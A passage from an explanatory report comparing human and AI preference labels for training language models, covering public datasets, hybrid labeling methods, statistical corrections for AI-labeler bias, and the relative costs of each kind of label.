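The three-point difference in the first row was not statistically significant. The gap after the length correction is larger, at six points, but two tests of the same kind of label can differ by that much. The corrected win rate for human labels alone was 61% in the main experiment and 67% here.

The human dataset already contained about 92,000 pairs, so adding more labels of any kind may have done little to improve a small reward model. Lee and colleagues suggest two setups for later work that might do better. A developer could train a policy on AI labels first and then collect human labels on its improved responses, or could add far more AI labels than human ones.

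Constitutional AI had also trained one reward model on human and AI labels, but people judged helpfulness and the AI labeler judged harm. Its success therefore doesn't show that mixing labels helps when people and AI judge the same quality.

### Public datasets labeled by people and by GPT-4

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 preference datasets by using each one to train TÜLU 2 13B, an open supervised fine-tuned model, with direct preference optimization. Each trained model's scores were averaged over 11 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The table shows nine of the 14 datasets.

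| Dataset | Who judged the responses | Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, average of separate ratings | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback, one overall rating | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 60.3 |
| Nectar | GPT-4 | 180,099 | 59.2 |
| Anthropic's conversations | Crowd workers | 158,530 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | Paid annotators | 9,270 | 58.0 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | GPT-4 | 19,465 | 56.9 |
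| None (the SFT model) | | | 56.8 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | Crowd workers | 9,686 | 56.2 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | Volunteers | 20,465 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Volunteers | 34,269 | 51.5 |

GPT-4's labels took the top three places, but the datasets differed in much more than who labeled them. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) reports that UltraFeedback's instructions came from several sources and that four models, chosen at random from a pool of 17, answered each one. GPT-4 then rated every answer separately for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. In 2022, Anthropic's crowd workers made a single choice between two replies from much older models.

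Size explains some of UltraFeedback's lead. Ivison and colleagues also trained models on three subsets of 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with responses from strong, middling or weak models. The trained models scored between 57.3 and 58.1, about the same as with HelpSteer's 9,270 human-labeled pairs. But when the researchers cut Anthropic's data to UltraFeedback's full size, the model trained on it scored 57.8, more than three points below the one trained on UltraFeedback.

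AlpacaFarm offers the most closely matched comparison of human and GPT-4 labels, because both sets come from the same project. The model scored 0.7 points higher when trained on GPT-4's labels, but there were twice as many of them. Neither set changed the model's starting score by more than 0.6 points, so this is a poor test of either labeler. Switching GPT-4 from one overall rating to four separate ones made as much difference to the score on UltraFeedback as switching labelers did on AlpacaFarm.

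The dataset rankings also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Training on the 2023 Chatbot Arena votes cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3, which the researchers attribute to volunteers preferring more toxic responses. Without the safety category, that dataset would rank first among the human-labeled ones and third overall, behind Nectar and UltraFeedback. GPT-4 also judges responses in AlpacaEval, which supplies two of the 11 benchmarks, so datasets with GPT-4's labels may have had an advantage there.

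Ivison and colleagues then pooled six datasets, including UltraFeedback, Nectar, HelpSteer and Anthropic's conversations, to train a reward model on about 260,000 pairs. On RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model scores the better response higher, it scored 79.8, compared with 61.0 for a model trained on UltraFeedback alone. But the policy trained with the pooled reward model averaged 61.6, slightly below the 62.2 for the policy trained with the UltraFeedback one. With a larger reward model, pooling also lowered the policy's average, from 62.8 to 61.8.

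Pooling datasets didn't help in a wider test either. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on each of the popular public preference datasets and another on all of them combined. The combined model averaged 68.9 on seven tests, compared with 69.4 for the best single-dataset model. Which dataset ranked highest again depended on the goal. A model trained on 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes averaged only 61.7, but it was the best at predicting people's choices on other Chatbot Arena pairs, getting 69.4% right. A model trained on a version of UltraFeedback averaged 68.8 but predicted only 64.4% of those choices.

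### Choosing which pairs people label

Miranda (2024), in *Hybrid preferences*, describes a method from the research institute Ai2 for deciding which pairs deserve a human label. It rests on MultiPref, whose pairs have labels from GPT-4 as well as from crowd workers on Prolific. With both labels available, researchers can build any mixture they like and see how well it works:

1. Choose a human or a GPT-4 label for each pair, train a reward model on the resulting mixture, and measure its score on RewardBench. Repeat this for many mixtures.
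2. Describe each mixture by counting the human-labeled pairs with certain features, such as a long prompt or two similar responses.
3. Fit a regression model that predicts the RewardBench score from these counts.
4. Generate many new candidate mixtures, predict their scores without training on them, and choose the highest.

The regression is quadratic, which lets the benefit of human labels level off or reverse. Suppose that sending n thousand pairs with some feature to people raises the predicted score by 4n − n² points. Sending 2,000 pairs then gives the largest gain, four points, and sending 4,000 gives none. With a linear model, the best choice would be to send either all such pairs to people or none.

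On MultiPref, a mix of human and AI labels, about 37% of them human, produced a better reward model than human labels alone. Miranda reports similar patterns on HelpSteer2, Chatbot Arena and AlpacaFarm. Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderately complex requests. Miranda suggests that simple pairs may not need human labels, while the most complex pairs may be at least as hard for people as for models.

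A mixture of human and GPT-4 labels could beat all-human labels even if the human labels in it added nothing, because GPT-4's labels alone might beat them too. The estimated gain from sending particular kinds of pair to people is more relevant evidence that the human labels helped. But that estimate depends on RewardBench, which the method uses both to choose the mixture and to measure its success. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that raising a reward model's RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 did not consistently improve its results on other tests.

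Fitting the regression also requires human and AI labels on the same pairs, as well as many training runs. A developer therefore saves on human labels only by applying the fitted model to new data, and its recommendations might not carry over to an AI labeler with different weaknesses.

### Using human labels to guide the AI labeler

Liu, Zeng and colleagues at Skywork AI used a small number of human labels to improve a large AI-labeled dataset. They collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million after checking them in two stages.

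In the first stage, language models described each pair by its type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, and what a good response should contain. They also wrote a short labeling guideline for the pair. People checked these descriptions and chose the better response for a trusted "gold" set, while AI labelers supplied a larger "silver" set. The researchers then repeated three steps eight times:

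1. Train a reward model on the silver labels and test it on the gold ones.
2. Find unchecked pairs that resemble those the reward model got wrong or was unsure about.
3. Have several AI labelers judge these new pairs, with up to eight similar human-labeled pairs in the prompt as examples.

The second step focuses on where the reward model is weak. For each gold pair the model gets wrong, the system looks up eight similar pairs. It looks up four if the model gives the human choice a probability of 0.6, and one if the probability is 0.9.

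The second stage needed no further human labels. The researchers trained a separate reward model only on human-checked pairs. They then used it, the best model from the first stage and the AI labelers to decide which of the remaining labels to keep. People who checked samples of the results agreed with 86% of the labels the two reward models had kept and 92% of those the models had reversed.

Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the researchers, did the human labeling over about nine months. At the reported rate of 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, they would have produced roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, less than half a percent of the final dataset.

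To compare labeling methods, the researchers relabeled pairs from the gold set and counted how often each method reproduced the original human label.

| Labeling method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| AI with human curation and retrieved human examples | 93% | 84% |

The gold labels used as the standard here came from human annotators who could consult search engines and leading language models, and who had to check facts with a search engine. For many objective pairs, a language model had already marked each response correct or incorrect before the annotator read it. Some of the same models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also served as AI labelers.

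The standard itself contained some AI judgments, which should have favored AI labels. This makes it more convincing that AI alone did worse than people without AI tools, but less convincing that curated AI labels beat unaided people by six points on objective pairs.

On subjective pairs, human curation raised AI labels to the level of unaided people's labels, and the retrieved examples added another seven points. The AI labeler may have learned this team's tastes from those examples of earlier decisions, so the 84% may measure consistency with the team more than agreement with people in general. Annotators also discarded pairs they couldn't decide on, which probably raised every rate in the table.

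### Did the human labels improve training?

Liu, Zeng and colleagues also measured the effect on reward models. They started with a model that averaged 71.0 across their tests and added new pairs from the first round of curation. Filtering these pairs with AI labelers alone raised the score by 0.1, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Giving the AI labelers retrieved human examples added another 0.9.

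In a separate experiment, the same annotators labeled three similar sets of pairs with different amounts of help.

| What annotators could use | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The AI-written descriptions and guidelines as well | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search and AI tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Reward models trained on the three sets had already differed by up to 0.6 points before this test, so the first gain could be due to the choice of pairs. When people only read two responses and chose one, as crowd workers did in most earlier projects, their labels were hardly better than AI labels here. The large gain came from people who had clear criteria and could check facts and code, partly with the help of language models.

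The advantage grew over the eight rounds. Reward models finished at 72.2 when trained on unfiltered data and at 74.2 when trained on data filtered without human guidance. With human guidance, the score reached 79.0, or 83.0 when the researchers also reversed labels that the process had flagged as wrong and trained on those pairs. Reversing labels without human guidance made almost no difference. The model trained on unfiltered data barely improved after the first few rounds, so the gain can't come from the extra pairs alone.

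AI labels alone did better when the researchers combined all the models they had used, including some with web search. As a judge, this group averaged 86.0 on the seven tests, compared with 88.6 for the best finished reward model. The group scored higher on the two tests with checkable answers (89.6 to 87.2 on one and 87.8 to 83.4 on JudgeBench) but lower on the other five, which rely more on preferences. The researchers could not afford to label the whole dataset with the latest reasoning models, so their weak results for AI-only filtering may understate what a 2026 labeler could do, especially on math and code.

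The evidence on policies is encouraging but indirect. Reinforcement learning with an 8B reward model trained on the 26 million curated pairs raised Qwen2.5 7B's average score on four chat benchmarks from 40.0 after SFT to 52.3, compared with 49.0 using an older, larger Skywork reward model. The researchers did not train a policy on the same pairs without human guidance, so these scores don't show how much of the improvement came from the human labels.

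### How a few human labels can correct many AI labels

Statistical methods can combine the two kinds of label without relying on AI labelers to learn from examples. They address the bias that makes simple pooling fail. Suppose people prefer the longer response in 55% of a certain kind of pair, and an AI labeler prefers it in 70%. Pooling 1,000 human labels with 9,000 AI labels gives 68.5%, so the human labels hardly reduce the bias. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) warns that adding a few human comparisons to many AI ones does not generally correct such biases and may reinforce them.

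The same 1,000 human labels are far more useful if the AI labeler judges those pairs too. The difference between the two labels then measures its bias:

corrected estimate = AI average on the large set + (human average − AI average) on the shared set

Suppose the AI labeler prefers the longer response on 70% of the large set and 71% of the shared set, and people prefer it on 56% of the shared set. The corrected estimate of how often people prefer the longer response is 70 + (56 − 71), or 55%. If the shared pairs are a random sample, the estimate is correct on average, no matter how biased the AI labeler is. Statisticians call this kind of method prediction-powered inference.

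An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. A refined version of the method gives the AI labels less weight when they track human labels poorly. With the best weight, n human labels combined with AI labels are as informative as n / (1 − kappa²) human labels alone, if humans and the AI both choose each option about half the time and AI labels are almost unlimited.

| Agreement between AI and human labels | Kappa | 1,000 human labels become worth |
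|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.4 | about 1,190 |
| 75% | 0.5 | about 1,330 |
| 80% | 0.6 | about 1,560 |
| 90% | 0.8 | about 2,780 |
| 95% | 0.9 | about 5,260 |

At the agreement rates typical of chat preferences, adding even millions of AI labels would improve precision only about as much as collecting a third to a half more human labels. Noise in the human labels also limits the gain. If two people agree on 73% of pairs because each picks the generally favored response 84% of the time, an AI labeler that always picked the favored response would agree with one person on 84% of pairs. Adding its labels to 1,000 human labels would make the estimate only about as precise as one from 1,860 human labels. These figures apply to estimates of a single average, such as a win rate.

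Evaluators can also correct a win rate using the judge's error rates. They measure its sensitivity (how often it chooses a model's response when people do) and its specificity (how often it rejects the response when people do). Then

corrected win rate = (judge's win rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.70 would report a 55% win rate for a model that people prefer half the time. The formula corrects 0.55 to 0.50, but it becomes unstable as the judge approaches guessing, because the denominator approaches zero. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that calibrated judges can give less variable results than human evaluation alone, most clearly when the true win rate is near 50%. More accurate judges have this advantage over a wider range of win rates. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) also measures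 a judge's error rates on a small human-labeled sample and uses them in a statistical test that limits false positives even when the sample is small.

The same correction can be applied to the training loss. The developer calculates the loss with AI labels on all pairs, then adds the average difference between the human-label loss and the AI-label loss on the pairs that have both. On average, this equals the loss that human labels on every pair would have given. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* develops corrected versions of direct preference optimization and a related method, and proves that the related method uses the combined labels as efficiently as possible in its statistical model. *DeDPO* (2026) tested a correction of this kind on image generators and reports results that matched or exceeded those from training on human labels alone. AI labels for chat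 responses may be harder to correct, since the labeler's mistakes can depend on the subject and on facts it lacks.

### When correction fails

A small sample of human labels may measure an AI labeler's average bias well without showing which subjects it affects. If a developer spreads 500 human labels evenly over 50 subjects, each subject gets ten, and the standard error for its human average is about 16 percentage points, too large to detect most biases. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that evaluations can become biased or unstable when a judge's accuracy varies across items. It offers a version of its method that treats groups separately, though each group still needs enough human labels.

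The simple correction also assumes that the developer chose the shared pairs at random. Ai2 and Skywork instead chose pairs to send to people for particular reasons. If people label mainly the pairs on which a model does badly, the AI labeler will probably make larger errors on those pairs than on others, and subtracting those errors from the whole dataset will overcorrect. Developers can allow for this by weighting each pair based on its chance of selection, but they have to know that chance, and it can't be zero for any kind of pair.

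Some methods try to remove a bias without using data on what people prefer. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested this on length and found that it helped only when the correct ranking did not favor the same lengths as the judge. In SummEval, a set of summaries scored for quality by people, longer summaries also tended to get higher human scores. Removing the judge's preference for length lowered its success at finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43 across 20 articles. AlpacaFarm's crowd workers also tended to choose longer responses, so removing all preference for length from an AI labeler could make its labels agree less with theirs.

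Even a perfect correction only makes AI labels match those of the people in the sample. If those people miss factual errors that are stated confidently, the corrected labels will reflect the same mistakes. A thousand labels from crowd workers could make an AI labeler worse at judging medical advice, while a smaller sample from dietitians or doctors would at least correct it toward the right standard.

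## How much cheaper were AI labels?

In the two best-known comparisons, AI labels cost between a twelfth and a fiftieth as much as human labels. Both ratios exclude the cost of setting up and checking the AI labeler. With many 2026 models, an AI label costs less than a cent, so on a small project checking can cost far more than the labels. Systematic errors in AI labels can cancel the saving, though random errors rarely do.

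### Two list prices

Lee and colleagues estimated that labeling one pair of summaries cost $0.06 with AI and $0.67 with a person. The AI figure uses GPT-4's 2023 prices, which were $0.03 per 1,000 tokens of input and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of output (tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes). The average prompt had 830 tokens and the model's explanation had 61. With one run for each order of the summaries, the cost is

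2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 = $0.057

The human figure comes from Google Cloud's annotation service, which charged $90 to $129 per 1,000 units of 50 words for classifying text. The researchers took the midpoint, about $0.11 per unit. A post and its two summaries averaged 304 words, so the cost is

304 × $0.11 / 50 = $0.67

The ratio is just under 12, which the paper rounds down to "over 10x". It ranges from just under 10 to nearly 14 across Google's price range.

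Neither price is the actual cost of a label in the study. The AI labels came from PaLM 2, not GPT-4, and the human labels came from annotators OpenAI had paid by the hour for its 2020 project. Google's price was also for sorting text into categories, which may take less thought than comparing two summaries.

The AI estimate seems too low because it counts the prompt only once, while the researchers' method sends the whole prompt twice for each order, the second time with the model's explanation attached. At GPT-4's prices for both steps, each label would cost about $0.11, and the ratio would fall to about 6. Having the model state its choice at the end of its explanation would avoid the second charge.

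Some ways of using the AI labeler would have cost more than paying a person. Lee and colleagues also tried averaging 16 explanations for each of the two orders, which takes 32 runs per label. At the same price per run, each label would cost $0.91, and these labels matched people's choices less often.

### What AlpacaFarm paid

Dubois and colleagues reported paying crowd workers $0.25 per pair. The total came to $300 per 1,000 labels, and a 20% platform fee would explain the extra $50. The workers' median pay was $21 an hour, which implies about 43 seconds per pair. The researchers had aimed for $15 an hour, expecting a pair to take up to a minute. Labeling the 10,000 training pairs cost $3,000, and human evaluation of one finished model cost another $242.

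The pool of simulated annotators cost $12 per 1,000 labels, which is 25 times cheaper than the workers, and matched the workers' majority label about as often as another worker did. The paper's abstract gives a ratio of 50, based on the $6 that the researchers paid per 1,000 training labels.

Those training labels were cheaper because the researchers used a model to label only half of the pairs. They wanted to flip a quarter of the labels at random, so they labelled the other half randomly, which gives the opposite of the model's label half the time. The ratio of 50 therefore reflects deliberately worse labels, and 25 is the better estimate for a developer who wants good ones.

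AlpacaFarm's AI labels were still much cheaper than Lee and colleagues' $0.057. Only five of the 13 simulated annotators used GPT-4, and the others used cheaper models. The researchers also sent GPT-4 up to five pairs in one prompt, which spread the cost of the worked examples, and showed each pair in one random order instead of both.

Later estimates give larger ratios. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) puts the cost of a labeled example at $0.50 to $1.00 for people, a range taken from a 2021 paper, and $0.001 to $0.01 for a language model. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, a human preference label costs $1 or more, sometimes over $10 per prompt, while an AI label costs less than $0.01.

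| | Human label | AI label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, summaries | $0.67 | $0.057 | 12 |
| Dubois and colleagues, evaluation labels | $0.30 | $0.012 | 25 |
| Dubois and colleagues, training labels | $0.30 | $0.006 | 50 |
| *Balancing the Budget*, general estimate | $0.50 to $1.00 | $0.001 to $0.01 | 50 to 1,000 |
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, hate speech | $0.083 | $0.001 | 77 |
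| Lambert, preference labels in 2026 | $1 to over $10 | under $0.01 | over 100 |

The prices of human labels vary by a factor of more than 100, mostly because the tasks differ. A person can judge a short TikTok comment in seconds but may need many minutes to judge two long responses to a difficult prompt.

### What the human price leaves out

Large developers usually buy human labels from data vendors under contract. Lambert says a smaller contract costs about $500,000 and a typical one lasts six weeks, with weekly deliveries. At $1 to $10 per label, $500,000 buys 50,000 to 500,000 labels.

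Many of these labels may never be useful. The buyer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions, then use the early batches to find out where annotators have misunderstood them. The buyer can expect to discard a larger share of these batches than of later ones, and hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. If the training system isn't ready when the labels arrive, they become outdated because they describe responses from an older version of the model. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data they did not use in their final models.

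According to Lambert, some vendors delivered the promised data only after customers threatened legal or financial action. Vendors tend to put large or famous customers first, and buyers must book math or coding experts weeks ahead.

Rejected work can more than double the price of human labels. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a small study, annotators decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowd workers cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers had to pay all of them and kept only some workers' answers, so 100 usable examples cost $93.33. Local students cost more per 100 examples, at $68.75, but less per usable example because the researchers had recruited them carefully. NVIDIA left about half of its annotations out of HelpSteer2, so each label it released cost roughly twice what it paid per annotation.

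AlpacaFarm paid $6.50 to each of the 34 candidates in its qualification round, a total of $221, which adds about 7% to the $3,000. That leaves out the time of the five student authors who labeled the test questions. The researchers also dropped one worker whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time, and removed that person's labels.

Expert labels cost far more because each one takes so long. In GDPval, a professional took more than an hour to make a single comparison. At the $21 an hour that AlpacaFarm's crowd workers earned, each comparison would cost at least $21, about 70 times the price of an AlpacaFarm crowd label. Lawyers or doctors would expect higher pay.

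### The same AI label at 2026 prices

In November 2026, several capable models cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. They include Claude Sonnet 5.5, listed in Libnanews' *Costs of AI* (2026), and GPT-6.2 Sol, covered in Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol*. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5* announced the same price for an earlier model. With the token counts from Lee and colleagues' study, a label would cost

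2 × (830 × $2 + 61 × $10) / 1,000,000 = $0.0045

That is about a thirteenth of the 2023 figure. But many current models reason at length before they answer, and developers pay for the reasoning as output. If the model writes 2,000 tokens in each run, the label costs about four cents, or two-thirds of the original six.

| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Label with a 61-token explanation | Label with 2,000 tokens of reasoning |
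|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | $30 / $60 | $0.057 | $0.29 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $0.018 | $0.17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $0.0045 | $0.043 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.0002 | $0.002 |

A label from one of the most expensive models in the table could therefore cost more than half as much as one from an AlpacaFarm worker. Developers can't always choose the shorter output. Claude Fable 5.2 always reasons, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), although running requests in batches halves its price. In JudgeBench, reasoning helped most with math and code, so it is less worth paying for when the labeler is comparing two summaries.

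AI prices also varied widely in two other studies. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) estimated that each prediction would cost between $0.00002 and $0.28, depending on the model. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) had three crowd workers judge each example at a total cost of £0.41, or about $0.18 per worker. It estimated that GPT-5.2 Pro would cost $0.36 per example, twice as much as one worker, and that a model running on the researchers' own hardware would cost at most $0.0025.

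These figures go out of date quickly. OpenAI announced the small model GPT-5.6 Luna in June 2026 and cut its price by 80% in July, according to Woolf's (2026) timeline in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*. Libnanews notes that different models can split the same document into different numbers of tokens, so a label may cost different amounts from two models with the same list price.

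### The cost of checking the AI labeler

A developer needs some human labels to check whether the AI labeler works. Lee and colleagues tested their prompts on 3,000 to 4,000 human-labeled pairs per task, taken from existing datasets. A developer with a new task would have to buy the labels, and 3,500 of them at $0.67 each would cost about $2,300. Running one prompt on all 3,500 pairs would add about $200 at GPT-4's 2023 prices, or $16 at $2 and $10 per million tokens.

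The next table adds the $2,300 to the price of the AI labels. It ignores staff time and assumes one final prompt.

| Pairs to label | Human labels only | AI labels at 2023 prices, plus check | AI labels at $2 / $10, plus check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $6,700 | $2,900 | $2,400 |
| 92,000 | $61,500 | $7,600 | $2,800 |
| 1,000,000 | $669,000 | $59,500 | $6,900 |

For 10,000 pairs, human labeling costs less than three times as much as AI labeling at either AI price. The human check is most of the cost of AI labeling, so a thirteenfold drop in the price of AI labels lowers the total by less than a fifth. For a million pairs, the check hardly matters, and human labeling costs close to 100 times as much as AI labeling at current prices.

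A smaller check can be enough for a simple decision. The alternative annotator test needs 50 to 100 items labeled by at least three annotators, and three labels on each of 100 items would cost about $200. This sample could reveal a very poor labeler, but it couldn't reliably distinguish two prompts whose agreement with people differs by two points.

### Adjusting the price for random errors

A cheaper label may also contain less information. Suppose people prefer one style of answer to another by 55% to 45%, a lead of 10 percentage points. If a labeler is right with probability a and makes its errors at random, the lead in its labels shrinks to (2a − 1) × 10 points. The lead is 6 points at 80% accuracy and 4 points at 70%.

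The random error in a lead measured from n labels is roughly 1/√n. To keep that error equally small relative to the lead, the developer needs a number of labels proportional to

1 / (2a − 1)²

| Accuracy of each label | Labels needed to match 1,000 labels at 80% |
|---|---|
| 60% | 9,000 |
| 65% | 4,000 |
| 70% | 2,250 |
| 75% | 1,440 |
| 80% | 1,000 |
| 90% | 560 |

If people were right 80% of the time and the AI labeler 70%, Lee and colleagues' ratio of 12 would fall to about 5, and AlpacaFarm's ratio of 25 to about 11. With people still at 80%, AI labels at a twelfth of the human price would be the better buy until their accuracy fell to about 59%. At half a cent against $0.67 for a human label, that threshold would be about 52%, barely better than guessing. The formula is only a rough guide to training a reward model, because the model has to learn many preferences at once.

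By the same calculation, AlpacaFarm's cheapest labels were poor value for training. The random flips quadruple the number of labels needed, so $24 worth of the noisy labels would provide only as much information as $12 worth of the original ones.

The extra labels should come from new pairs, because an AI labeler that sees the same pair again will usually repeat its choice. New pairs require more prompts, responses and training, though the added training costs little for a small model. In *Balancing the Budget*, a light form of fine-tuning for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took about an hour per 10,000 examples, on a chip that rented for $1.75 an hour.

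### Why more labels can't fix a systematic error

If random error were the only problem, developers would rarely have a financial reason to hire people. But AI labelers also make systematic errors, and these don't average out. When a developer uses labels to estimate a percentage, such as a model's win rate,

average squared error = bias² + (standard error)²

Collecting more labels reduces sampling error but not bias. Suppose an AI labeler overstates a model's win rate by five percentage points. A million labels at just under half a cent each would cost about $4,500, and the estimate would still be five points too high. A hundred unbiased human labels would cost $30 at AlpacaFarm's price. If the true win rate is near 50%, their estimate would have a standard error of five points, making it equally accurate on average.

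| Bias of the AI labeler | Human labels that match an unlimited number of AI labels | Cost at $0.30 each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 625 | $188 |
| 3 points | 278 | $83 |
| 5 points | 100 | $30 |
| 10 points | 25 | $8 |

A hundred human labels are too few to train a reward model, which has to estimate preferences for thousands of kinds of prompt and response. When labels are this scarce, random error in the human labels can easily exceed the AI labeler's bias. As the developer buys more human labels, their random errors average out, while the AI labeler's bias remains.

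Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. He recommends that newcomers try AI feedback first and expects larger operations to add human labels eventually. This fits the calculation above, since a larger budget buys more labels, which can average out more of the noise. Human data has low bias only if the goal is to match people's preferences.

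### When does the saving survive?

The saving is clearest on tasks like summarization, where policies trained on human and AI labels performed about equally well. It is harder to assess when AI labels produce a weaker policy. In AlpacaFarm, the policy trained on $3,000 worth of human labels had a win rate five points higher than the one trained on GPT-4's labels. At the simulated pool's average price, 10,000 AI labels would have cost $120. A research group testing dozens of training methods might gladly accept the weaker policy to save $2,880, but a company with millions of users would probably pay the difference.

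AI labels have another advantage when the policy changes often and its latest responses need labeling. At $2 and $10 per million tokens, a developer could label 50,000 new pairs of summaries for about $230 without waiting for a vendor's weekly deliveries. The developer would need to repeat the human check only when the responses had changed enough to raise doubts about the labeler.

In specialist work, the price per label can be misleading. A dietitian's label might cost thousands of times as much as an AI's, but the dietitian could catch a dangerous omission that the AI always misses.
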